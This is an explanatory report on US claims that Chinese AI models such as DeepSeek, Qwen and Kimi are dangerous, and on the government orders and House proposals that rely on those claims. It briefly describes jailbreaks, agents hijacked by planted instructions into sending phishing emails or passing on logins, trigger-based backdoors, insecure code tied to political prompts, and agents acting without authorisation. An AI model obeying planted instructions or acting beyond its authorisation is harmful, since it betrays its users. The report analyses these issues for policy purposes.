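# Claims that Chinese AI models are dangerous, and their use in US–China competition

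## What is claimed, and what a claim must show to justify a restriction

Since early 2025, American officials, legislators and AI companies have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) models from China are unsafe and that the United States should restrict their use. In this dispute, a Chinese model is one developed by a company based in the People's Republic of China, wherever the model runs. Many of the same people cite safety findings to support export controls, which require a government licence to supply listed goods or technology, here mainly AI chips, to foreign buyers. The measures under discussion would also shield Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper rivals, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. But a model can be both a commercial threat and a safety problem, so a rival's interest in calling it unsafe does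 not settle whether the claim is true.

Two releases made the dispute urgent. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, published R1, a low-cost model. The Straits Times' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026) says it sent shockwaves through the technology world. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, of Beijing, launched Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one public ranking of front-end coding. The model became available for anyone to download eleven days after its launch.

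K3 was less impressive at hacking. Two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed it well behind the best American models in their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It looks for security flaws in foreign models and also assesses the state of international AI competition, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

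Besides DeepSeek and Moonshot, the companies mentioned most often are Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, which makes the GLM models; and MiniMax. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, lists these five plus Baidu and Tencent as leading developers. Zhipu is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence.

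American firms already use Chinese models. Airbnb runs a customer-service agent on Qwen, DoorDash sends some internal tasks through Kimi, and Anysphere built a model for its coding tool Cursor on a version of Kimi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Nobody knows exactly how common this is. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, 60 percent of its American traffic, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process), went to freely downloadable models, most of them Chinese. That figure leaves out companies that run such models privately and those that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the true share could be higher or lower.

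### How a Chinese model reaches its user

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has set. The developer of a closed model keeps this file private. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model, and the leading Chinese developers release many of their models in this form.

A Chinese model can reach an American in three ways. Someone can use the developer's own app or website. A company can connect its software to the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), and its customers may never learn which model answers them. Or a company can download the weights and run them on its own machines, or pay an American provider to run them. A model that runs on servers someone else controls is called a hosted model, and who controls those servers matters a great deal for most of the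 claims below.

| | Developer's app | Developer's API | Downloaded weights, run by the user or an American provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives what users type | The Chinese developer | The Chinese developer and the company that built the product | The company using the model and its provider, if it has one |
| Who can change or withdraw the model | The Chinese developer | The Chinese developer | Whoever runs the copy |
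| Who controls filters and monitoring | The Chinese developer | The Chinese developer, plus any checks the company adds | Whoever runs the copy, who can also remove the safeguards |
| Slant or weaknesses trained into the weights | Present | Present | Present, unless someone retrains the model |

The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products partly because DeepSeek stores its users' data on servers in China, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026). That reason does not apply to a downloaded copy of the model running on a private server. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that nothing users type into such a copy goes back to the developer. The developer also can no longer alter or withdraw it.

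TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's political censorship appears to be in the model's weights rather than in a filter on the company's service, so every copy of the model has it. The difference between the weights and the service also limits what any one test can prove. CAISI's staff evaluated DeepSeek V4 by running the weights on cloud servers they chose, so their results apply to the model and not to how DeepSeek's app handles data. Likewise, a security hole in the iPhone app is not evidence of a defect in the weights.

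Real cases don't always fit one column. A routing service may send a request to servers in either country, and Cursor's users may be working with a model derived from Kimi without knowing it. Downloading a model can also leave a company with obligations to the developer. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* notes that the K3 licence requires a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

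### Six families of claim

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security and China Select committees (2026) wrote to Airbnb about its use of Qwen. The five-page letter is a good sample of the case against Chinese models because it contains four separate complaints. One is data exposure, meaning that whatever a company sends to a Chinese developer's API may reach the Chinese state, since the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to support intelligence work, and that small fragments of business information can reveal more when combined.

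Another complaint is that the models have weak safeguards, the training and filters that should make a model refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. Testers often report jailbreaks together with agent hijacking. An agent is an AI system that can act, for instance by sending email or running code, and an attacker hijacks it by planting instructions in material it reads, so that it serves the attacker instead of its user. In simulations that NIST describes, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' login details. Hijacking therefore harms the agent's own user, whereas a person who jailbreaks a model wants the harmful output.

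A third group of claims concerns political slant and hidden behaviour. Anyone can find slant by asking the right question, and it has an obvious source in China's 2023 rules for generative AI, which require output to reflect "socialist core values". Hidden behaviour is harder to find. It could be a backdoor, which is behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only on a particular trigger. It could also be an unplanned side effect, such as the less secure code that the security firm CrowdStrike reported from DeepSeek R1 when prompts touched on politically sensitive topics.

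The fear of dangerous capability is about misuse, which means a person intentionally using a model to do harm. In their joint November report, the House Homeland Security and China Select committees (2026) relay an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools by itself. According to UK AISI, open weights make this worse because a developer that has released them can no longer monitor or ban users, or recall the model.

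In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to CAISI's DeepSeek results by presenting the models' weakness as the reason to avoid them. Fourteen months later, the committees presented a Chinese model's strength as the reason. The two positions are compatible, because a capable model with poor safeguards is worse than a weak one, but they rest on different evidence, and a finding that supports one may count against the other.

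Uncontrolled agents are a newer worry, absent from the Airbnb letter. The harm is misbehaviour, meaning a harmful or unauthorised action that an AI system takes without being asked. It can happen even if no malicious user or attacker is involved. If such an agent ran on downloaded weights, its developer could not shut it off.

The last family of claims is that Chinese companies copied American technology through distillation. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. ExecutiveGov reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies linked six Chinese companies, including all five named above, to large-scale distillation of American models. Proof that a company took technology this way would not show that the resulting model endangers its users, so it would have to support a different kind of measure, such as a penalty on the company.

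One prominent argument fits none of these families. The House Homeland Security and China Select committees compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later funded a $5 billion program to remove it. The committees fear the same dependence in AI, with low prices now and harder terms later. Uren considers this the real danger and finds the committees' report vague on the security risks. The argument is about leverage and market share, and it would hold even if every Chinese model were perfectly safe. It may well justify subsidies for American open-weight models.

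### Four questions to put to a claim

A restriction based on a model's origin treats otherwise similar models differently because of their developers' nationality. To justify this on safety grounds, a claim must show that the model is more dangerous than comparable models from elsewhere (comparison), that its origin explains the difference (cause), how the danger would lead to harm (route), and that the restriction would reduce that harm (remedy). A claim that fails one of these tests may still be true, and may still justify a different rule.

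A claim must show by comparison that the model is worse than non-Chinese models of the same kind and date. NIST's September 2025 evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, only one of which, OpenAI's gpt-oss, had open weights. It compared R1, released in January, with GPT-5, released in August. A gap between those two could reflect the developer's nationality, open weights or seven months of progress. The same doubt applies to the November House report's warning that Chinese models may carry risks that ordinary tests miss. Uren observes that this is presumably true of any AI system.

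Remler rejects the emphasis on comparing Chinese models with American ones. He argues that a Chinese system that can run a cyber campaign unaided threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better at it, and that rankings breed complacency when the American lead grows. This is a persuasive reason to test Chinese models and prepare defences, but a much weaker reason to single them out, because an equally capable open-weight model from any other country would pose the same threat in an attacker's hands.

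A claim must also show that the fault comes from Chinese origin rather than from open weights, low spending on safety, or the model's age. In its assessment of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, CAISI notes that users who run any open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to jailbreak and hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, which would count against treating weak safeguards as a national trait. Advocates of restrictions often skip this step. The House Homeland Security and China Select committees told Airbnb that Qwen has "identical structural vulnerabilities" to those found in DeepSeek, reasoning that both developers are subject to the same censorship rules, but they cited no test of Qwen. Lutnick went further and concluded from three DeepSeek models that relying on "foreign AI" is dangerous.

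A model's Chinese origin is still a plausible explanation for some kinds of claimed risk. Remler grants that any capable system without adequate safeguards poses certain risks, but argues that the most serious ones come from a party-state that tolerates no independent centres of power. Advocates of restrictions can cite laws that bear on political slant and on data held in China, but no such law bears on susceptibility to jailbreaks, so there they need other evidence that nationality matters.

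To meet the test of route, a claim must show that the harm arises in the way people actually use the model. The Airbnb letter warned at length about data sent through an API, then asked whether the company used one. Defenders of open weights make the opposite mistake when they treat local hosting as a complete answer. In Just Security's article, which argues for restrictions, the author rightly concedes that a locally run model sends no data to China, but correctly replies that it is still slanted and susceptible to planted instructions.

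To justify a restriction, a claim must also show that the restriction would reduce the harm. A ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, as the same author says, and criminals abroad would ignore it. The Decoder doubts that an American ban would do much about cyberattacks, since open models also help defenders. Placing a company on the Entity List controls what Americans supply to it but does not by itself stop them from using its models. The American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated models from Zhipu, which is on the list. The disclosure rule that the Trump administration was considering in November 2026 would tell Airbnb's customers that the company uses Qwen, but it would not make Qwen safer.

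Officials reply that governments need not wait for proof of harm. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred the Russian firm Kaspersky's antivirus software because Russian law could compel the company's cooperation and the software had privileged access to customers' machines. The decision did not depend on how well the software worked. This precedent applies to a Chinese developer's app, and fairly well to its API. It applies poorly to downloaded model weights, because the developer has no continuing access to the machine. Extending the precedent to them would require evidence that the weights already contain something harmful.

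### An invented case

Suppose an insurer in Ohio uses a Chinese open-weight model, hosted on an American provider's servers, for an agent that reads customers' emails and pays small refunds. A laboratory reports that the agent obeyed instructions planted in an email in 30 of 100 trials, compared with 3 of 100 for a leading closed American model. A legislator proposes to bar insurers from using Chinese models.

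An American open-weight model released in the same month obeys the planted instructions in 24 of its 100 trials. That shrinks the difference from 27 trials to 6, which could easily be chance with only 100 trials per model. A second Chinese model obeys 8 times, and the first drops to 5 after engineers give it extra training against planted instructions. The cause looks like neglected training, not nationality. There is a real route to harm, since strangers write the emails and the agent can spend money. But under the ban, the insurer would probably switch to the American open-weight model, which would cut successful hijackings by only about a fifth. Requiring a person to approve each refund, whatever the model, would do far more than the ban.

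Now suppose instead that the insurer's staff paste medical files into the Chinese developer's own app. The files reach the developer's servers, and the risk comes from the developer's legal position. American apps also keep what people type, but their owners are not subject to China's intelligence law. A ban on the app in insurance offices would stop the transfer, and it could do so without affecting the copy of the model on the American provider's servers.

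## Which restrictions exist or are proposed, and the reasons officials give

By late November 2026, American governments had restricted their own and their contractors' use of Chinese models, but not use by other private companies. Most of these rules name one developer, DeepSeek, and officials justify them mainly by the risk to government data. Proposals to cover other developers or private firms are based more on concerns about copied technology and commercial dependence.

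### Bans on government devices and systems

The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, the month DeepSeek released its R1 model. The Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. The agencies acted at their own discretion rather than under a common rule, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*.

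Several states did the same for their own employees. NDTV Profit names Texas and Virginia, and IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) adds New York and Tennessee. Members of Congress from both parties backed a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. In late 2025, Congress restricted DeepSeek's use on intelligence agencies' systems, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

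Banning DeepSeek's app on government devices is a reasonable response to data exposure. It keeps officials from pasting draft contracts into the app, and it inconveniences them little because they can use another chatbot. But the ban doesn't cover contractors that run DeepSeek's weights on their own servers, or officials who switch to Kimi, another Chinese chatbot.

Other governments have also restricted DeepSeek. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February 2025 over worries about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* lists Taiwan and Belgium among the governments that prohibit officials from using it. Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands restrict its use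 by civil servants.

Commercial protection is a poor explanation for the bans in Belgium and the Czech Republic, because neither country has an AI company that stands to gain much from DeepSeek's exclusion. Both governments may have followed their allies' lead, though, so the bans in seven countries may not be independent findings of danger. Like the American device bans, these foreign bans cover what public servants use at work, so they give little support to a rule for private companies.

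### The federal removal order against DeepSeek

The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets the government replace such piecemeal bans with a single order. The Federal Acquisition Security Council, which has members from several agencies, reviews risks in the technology the government buys. On the council's recommendation, the Secretary of Homeland Security can order civilian agencies to stop buying a product and remove it from their systems. Secretary Markwayne Mullin used this power against DeepSeek in Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01.

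The order appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 20 October 2026, but Mullin almost certainly signed it on 24 July. ExecutiveGov takes that date from the published notice, and MeriTalk, which quotes the signed order, gives the same one. *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley on The Legal 500, also gives 24 July and adds that the order took effect that day. CyberScoop instead dates the signing to 26 June, and Cybernews to 26 July.

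ExecutiveGov reports that agencies had 60 days from the order's issuance to ask for an exception. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order.

Agencies must keep DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products out of every purchasing channel, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They must also remove what they already have, and this requirement is broader, also covering "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency may therefore have to delete an American vendor's software even if the vendor has never used DeepSeek's own service. To get an exception, an agency must show why it needs one, for instance because removal would disrupt a mission-critical function, and explain how it would reduce the risk in the meantime. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency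 (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), decides each request. The DHS secretary reviews the order every year.

According to The Legal 500, contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clauses must also make a reasonable inquiry into whether they or their subcontractors supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them while performing the contract. They must report any they find within three business days. A firm whose programmers used a DeepSeek-based coding assistant on a government project would apparently have to report that, even if the software it delivered contained no AI.

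Most of DHS's reasons concern data. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives cyber and intelligence authorities wide access to private companies' infrastructure. DeepSeek collects personal information when users open an account, and may also fingerprint their devices (recognise them by their technical characteristics). Officials and vendors might type sensitive material into prompts. Mullin wrote that this, combined with public information, "could produce actionable intelligence on U.S. persons and/or government programs".

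CyberScoop points out that some of this applies to any hosted chatbot, so the case for treating DeepSeek differently depends on Chinese law and how the authorities apply it.

According to TechRadar, DHS also warned that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and cited research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. Those flaws are in the app, not in the models' weights. MeriTalk reports that DHS also warned that DeepSeek's models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, a concern that applies to every copy of the models.

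These reasons do not match the order's scope very well. If a vendor runs DeepSeek's weights on servers in Virginia, its customers open no DeepSeek account and send nothing to China, yet the product appears to fall under the removal requirement. Only the warnings about malware and bad output could justify that, and they have the weakest support. DHS could make a better argument based on enforcement, because an agency often can't see which copy of a model a vendor uses, and a vendor could switch from its own servers to DeepSeek's cheap API without telling anyone. A blanket rule avoids having to inspect every vendor's set-up. Still, a contract term requiring American hosting would address much of this problem if the government checked compliance.

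Mullin's order also names only DeepSeek, though its reasons also apply to Alibaba, which is subject to the same Chinese laws. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations. Other parts of the government were under orders to remove a Chinese model at the time. The data risk from the website was probably small, because proposed regulations are public.

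Civilian agencies' national security systems fall outside Mullin's order. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders under the same Act. Both appear in full in a spreadsheet on the government's contracting website, and neither gives any reasons, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). Unlike the civilian order, neither extends to products developed using DeepSeek implementations. This is odd if such products are a serious danger, since the defence and intelligence agencies hold the most sensitive data, though those agencies may have other rules that cover such products.

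None of these orders binds private businesses or individuals outside government work. China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, objected to the orders, telling Reuters that China opposes what she called the over-generalization of national security.

### Options for reaching private companies

In July 2026 Axios described several further steps the US government could take against Chinese models. It could put developers on the Entity List, issue official warnings, or make the companies that host the models liable.

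In 2025, a US interagency committee approved Entity List designations for DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, all of which officials had flagged as national security risks. The administration then held the listings back to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters' *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026). Because the reason was diplomatic, readers can infer little from the delay about how dangerous DeepSeek is. Similarly, a listing after a breakdown in trade talks would not be evidence that DeepSeek's models had become more dangerous.

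The Pentagon keeps a separate list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H. The Federal Register (2026) published a new edition in June. To be listed, a company must qualify as a Chinese military company, do business such as manufacturing or commercial services, and operate directly or indirectly in the United States. The conditions do not include whether its products are safe to use.

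A warning would not be binding, but it might lead lawyers at cautious companies to advise against using a model. Making hosts liable would have more force, because it would put pressure on the American cloud companies that run the models for others. The effect on safety would depend on which models the liability covered. If hosts had to pay for harm caused by any poorly secured model, they would have a reason to test every model they run. If they were liable only for Chinese models, many would probably drop them, and some customers would run the weights themselves, with less outside monitoring.

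That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen intellectual property through distillation, Reuters reports.

By November officials were discussing a milder plan, which would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. The Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had considered it. Three people described it to Reuters as a way to discourage reliance on the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support inside the administration or would become a formal rule. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed the plan and said that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

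Disclosure could help customers if it covered where their data goes. But customers could not tell from a notice that a company uses Qwen whether their messages go to Alibaba or stay with an American provider, which is what matters for data exposure. A company that sent the same messages to a careless American provider would not have to disclose anything. These omissions make the plan a poor safety measure, though they may not trouble its supporters, since its purpose is to discourage the use of Chinese models.

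### The House committees' joint report

Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, opened their inquiry on 29 April 2026. They presented it as an investigation of national security and cybersecurity risks, according to the committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). Over seven months, the two committees collected documents and briefings from three companies that use Chinese models, held private roundtables and received classified briefings. They also examined American industrial policy, asking whether the country's open-weight strategy leaves companies with a choice between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the press release issued with the report on 20 November.

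The committees made five findings:

1. American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Low cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and the United States has no open-weight alternative that competes on price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones.
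4. China deliberately uses open-weight releases to make other countries dependent, with backing from state policy and capital, and its companies have begun to charge for what they offered cheaply.
5. The risks grow as the models become more capable, and the models' behaviour and security may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

Only the fifth finding is mainly about whether the models are safe to use. It takes up about five of the nineteen pages of findings, while the argument that China seeks dependence takes up seven.

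American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese models when used through an API. Uren notes that the committees did not work out what it costs a company to host a model itself. That company has to pay for hardware and staff, so the gap may be much smaller.

The committees cite Chinese sources for their claim about strategy. China's cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Researchers at a state academy described an approach that combines cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning users find it hard to leave. The chairmen also point to developers that run at a heavy loss with help from state investment funds and subsidised computing, and to reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its best models.

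This is fairly good evidence that parts of the Chinese state want foreign users to become dependent, but weaker evidence about why any particular company releases its weights. A developer may simply want to build a reputation or win customers for its paid service.

On security, the chairmen cite cyber tests of a Zhipu model and a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a tool powered by DeepSeek. Both examples concern what attackers can do with a Chinese model, and don't show that an American company endangers itself by using one. The report did not establish that the three companies' use of Chinese models had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Three companies are a small sample, so this doesn't prove the models safe. The report's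 classified annex may contain stronger evidence, but the public can't assess it.

### What the committees recommend

The strictest of the committees' twelve recommendations would extend the DeepSeek order to every Chinese developer by banning "PRC-developed AI models" from federal information systems and federal contract work, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. The committees also want to remove Chinese models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them. A holiday-rental site could still run Qwen under these proposals, except for work on a federal contract.

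Extending the order would remove the inconsistency between DeepSeek and Alibaba, but it would also require deciding which models count as Chinese. This is difficult because developers often build new models on old ones. An American company could, for example, take Kimi's weights, train them heavily on its own data and give the result a new name. The committees therefore recommend standards for recording where a model comes from, and an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and components inside a product.

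Such a list would be useful whether or not Congress bans anything. A hospital that learned of a weakness in one version of a model could immediately check whether any of its software contained it, whether the model was American or Chinese. The proposals to have CISA coordinate reports of AI-related cyber incidents and to set up an independent board to investigate serious ones would also be useful without a ban, and would apply equally well to models from either country. The committees also want the government to test foreign models systematically for vulnerabilities. The results could show whether the problems differ by country, but only if testers ran the same tests on comparable American models.

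The committees' largest proposal is a national open-weight initiative that would give American developers public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to leading American models for training. Federal agencies would be the first customers. The committees also suggest a prize contest like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Uren supports the plan and expects that OpenAI and Anthropic would fight training on their models' outputs. His prediction is a reason to doubt that the report simply favors the leading American AI companies, since one of its main proposals would help new competitors copy their models legally.

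Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also thinks the main issue is that the US has failed to compete in cheap open models. He told Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that companies and utilities will ignore security to get a lower upfront cost. If he is right, a subsidised American model would reduce dependence on China, but a utility that connects a Chinese model to its systems without checking it is unlikely to check a cheap American one either.

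None of the recommendations had become law when Yeni Şafak reported on them, but attention from Congress may still have some effect. Mint reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". That wording suggests a fear of future restrictions or political trouble more than the discovery of a flaw in the models.

### The comparison with Huawei and DJI

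The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the China committee open their report with two earlier cases, from which they conclude that the federal government gets warnings about Chinese technology early but acts on them too late. In 2012, the House intelligence committee warned that Huawei and ZTE equipment threatened American networks, but Congress did not pay to remove it until years later. DJI, a Chinese drone maker, then sold cheap drones to police departments, farmers and the operators of power grids and pipelines. Many of these buyers relied on DJI's drones by the time the federal government moved to restrict new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

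They argue that AI is a harder case because anyone can copy a model, rename it and build it into other products. An inspector can see a radio on a tower but not a model inside a customer-service program. This is true and supports their proposal for a bill of materials.

Lock-in is a real concern with AI models, but probably a smaller one for each company than it was for the rural carriers. A carrier with Huawei equipment needs spare parts and software updates from Huawei. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them if the developer raises its prices or Beijing cuts off access, although its copy will gradually fall behind newer models. The chairmen themselves say that removing technology such as Huawei's took years, whereas replacing a model can take months.

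### Which claims each measure relies on

Officials have not given reasons for every measure. Where they have not, the table gives the claim that best fits what the measure does.

| Measure | Whom it binds or would bind | Legal basis | Claims it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency and state bans, from 2025 | Government staff | Each government's or agency's control over its own systems | Data exposure fits best |
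| Limit on DeepSeek in intelligence systems, late 2025 | Intelligence agencies | Act of Congress | Data exposure fits best |
| DHS Order 2026-01 | Civilian agencies and their contractors | Supply chain security act of 2018 | Data exposure; also possible malware and biased or harmful output |
| Parallel War and intelligence orders | Defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors | Same act | No reasons given |
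| Entity listing of DeepSeek, approved but on hold | Suppliers of controlled goods to DeepSeek | Export control rules | A general national security risk |
| Liability for hosts, an option in July 2026 | Companies that run models for others | Not settled | Weak safeguards and dangerous capability fit best |
| Sanctions, raised in July 2026 | Chinese developers | Not settled | Distillation |
| Website disclosure, under discussion in November 2026 | Companies that use Chinese models | Not settled | Commercial dependence |
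| House committees' proposed bans | Federal agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure | New rules or legislation | Dependence, distillation, dangerous capability and hidden behaviour |
| South Korean ministries' block, February 2025 | Ministry staff | Ministries' control over their own systems | Data exposure |

Officials justify most of the rules now in force by citing the risk of data exposure, which depends more on who runs the model than the other claimed risks do. Weak safeguards are a minor part of the official reasons, even though CAISI has published measurements of them and Lutnick cited those results when he warned against foreign AI. No measure is based on the fear of uncontrolled agents.

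## Audits and records: where user data goes and whom the developers serve

Most of the rules against DeepSeek rest on the fear that what its users type will reach the Chinese state. An auditor can test part of this by watching what the phone app sends and to which address. Outsiders can't see who reads the data once it is on a server, so officials rely on Chinese law and the developers' ties to the state for the rest of the argument.

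### What an audit found in DeepSeek's iPhone app

NowSecure (2025), a company that tests mobile apps, published its audit on 6 February 2025, twelve days after DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's download chart. Its staff ran the app on real Apple devices, recorded the traffic, and used a tool called Frida to monitor the app's encryption functions as they ran. They therefore observed the flaws directly rather than inferring them from a privacy policy.

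When a user first opened DeepSeek's app, it sent some registration and device details without encryption, including the phone's language and operating system. Apple blocks such traffic by default, but the company had switched that protection off for the whole app. Anyone with access to the network could read or alter these details. NowSecure pointed out that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into American internet providers in late 2024 and would have been able to do this.

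The app also used triple DES, an outdated encryption method, and stored the key in its code, where anyone who takes the app apart can find it. In the case NowSecure traced, this encryption protected only a user ID. NowSecure also recovered a username, a password and encryption keys from a file on the device, though an attacker would generally need physical access to the unlocked phone to do the same.

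The unencrypted requests NowSecure printed carried device details, and the addresses it lists for the chat itself all use encrypted connections. So although NowSecure's summary lists prompts among the data at risk, the audit doesn't show that a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network could read someone's conversation with DeepSeek. DeepSeek receives the conversation in any case.

The app also sent device information to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by ByteDance, and to Intercom, which supplies customer-messaging software. One Volcengine address was on an American company's network in the United States, so a server's location is weak evidence of who receives the data. The app collected the device's name, which on an iPhone often includes the owner's name. NowSecure's co-founder told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that this collection was "on the edge of advanced device fingerprinting".

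NowSecure uses a hypothetical example to show why such details matter. Two people ask the app the same question about nanoparticles. One appears to be a student writing a paper, while the other has a new iPad whose connection is registered to FirstNet, the American network for emergency services, and would be an obvious target for espionage.

These are real faults, but they are weak evidence of a specifically Chinese danger. NowSecure published no comparable test of an American chatbot's app, and it says many apps collect data in this way. It also sells app testing, which gives it a reason to stress the risk. The encryption flaws look more like careless engineering than a design for spying. A key left in the code helps any hacker, and Beijing could ask DeepSeek for the data directly.

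NowSecure's findings describe the app as it was in February 2025, and the company advises testing every new version. The Department of Homeland Security still cited research on flaws in the iPhone app when it ordered DeepSeek's removal in July 2026. NowSecure also told organisations to remove the app, but suggested they could keep using DeepSeek's model by running it themselves or through a host such as Microsoft.

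South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, could question DeepSeek, which an app tester can't do. In April 2025 the commission said that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to Volcengine without the users' consent. DeepSeek told the commission that it had since stopped. This is better evidence of mishandled conversations than anything in the NowSecure audit, although Volcengine is a cloud company and not a government agency.

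### What Chinese law allows, and what is on record

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies ask for that help. Article 8 requires their work to respect people's rights, but this wording gives a company little protection without an independent court where it can challenge a demand.

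American agencies can also compel OpenAI or Google to hand over data, but an American company, unlike a Chinese one, can fight the order before a judge who doesn't answer to the agency, and sometimes wins. The developer's nationality therefore explains part of the risk to data on a Chinese developer's servers, though it doesn't explain security flaws such as a badly stored encryption key.

When John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, opened the inquiry into Airbnb and Anysphere, he said that Chinese AI companies "could turn over data they collect" from the two firms if Beijing asked, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. He was describing what the state may legally demand, not reporting that it had demanded anything. Neither NowSecure nor the South Korean regulator reported a transfer to an intelligence agency,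 but this is only slightly reassuring because a secret demand would leave no public trace. The legal power alone is a good enough reason to keep draft defence contracts off DeepSeek's servers, though it is a weaker reason to keep recipes or holiday plans off them.

A recent episode at Zhipu comes closer to documented cooperation. On 14 August 2026 the company published a ledger of flaws it had found in other companies' software. The consulting firm Garnaut Global, run by former Australian and American national security officials, counted 2,436 flaws in products from Microsoft, Intel, Google and others, and said Zhipu had told the affected companies about only 5 percent of them. Ten days later Zhipu replaced the ledger with a notice that the Chinese government would manage such flaws through several databases, including one run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency. *Z.ai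 founders worked on research funded by China institute*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, describes Garnaut's report and says Zhipu did not respond to requests for comment.

If Garnaut is right, Zhipu, a leading developer, agreed to give a spy agency information that hackers could use against American companies. The ledger recorded flaws that Zhipu had found, not what its customers had typed, so it is not evidence about user data. Still, a software company would be unwise to paste its unpublished code into Zhipu's hosted service.

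### How Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese models

Airbnb told the House committees that it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Jones's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had called Qwen "fast and cheap".

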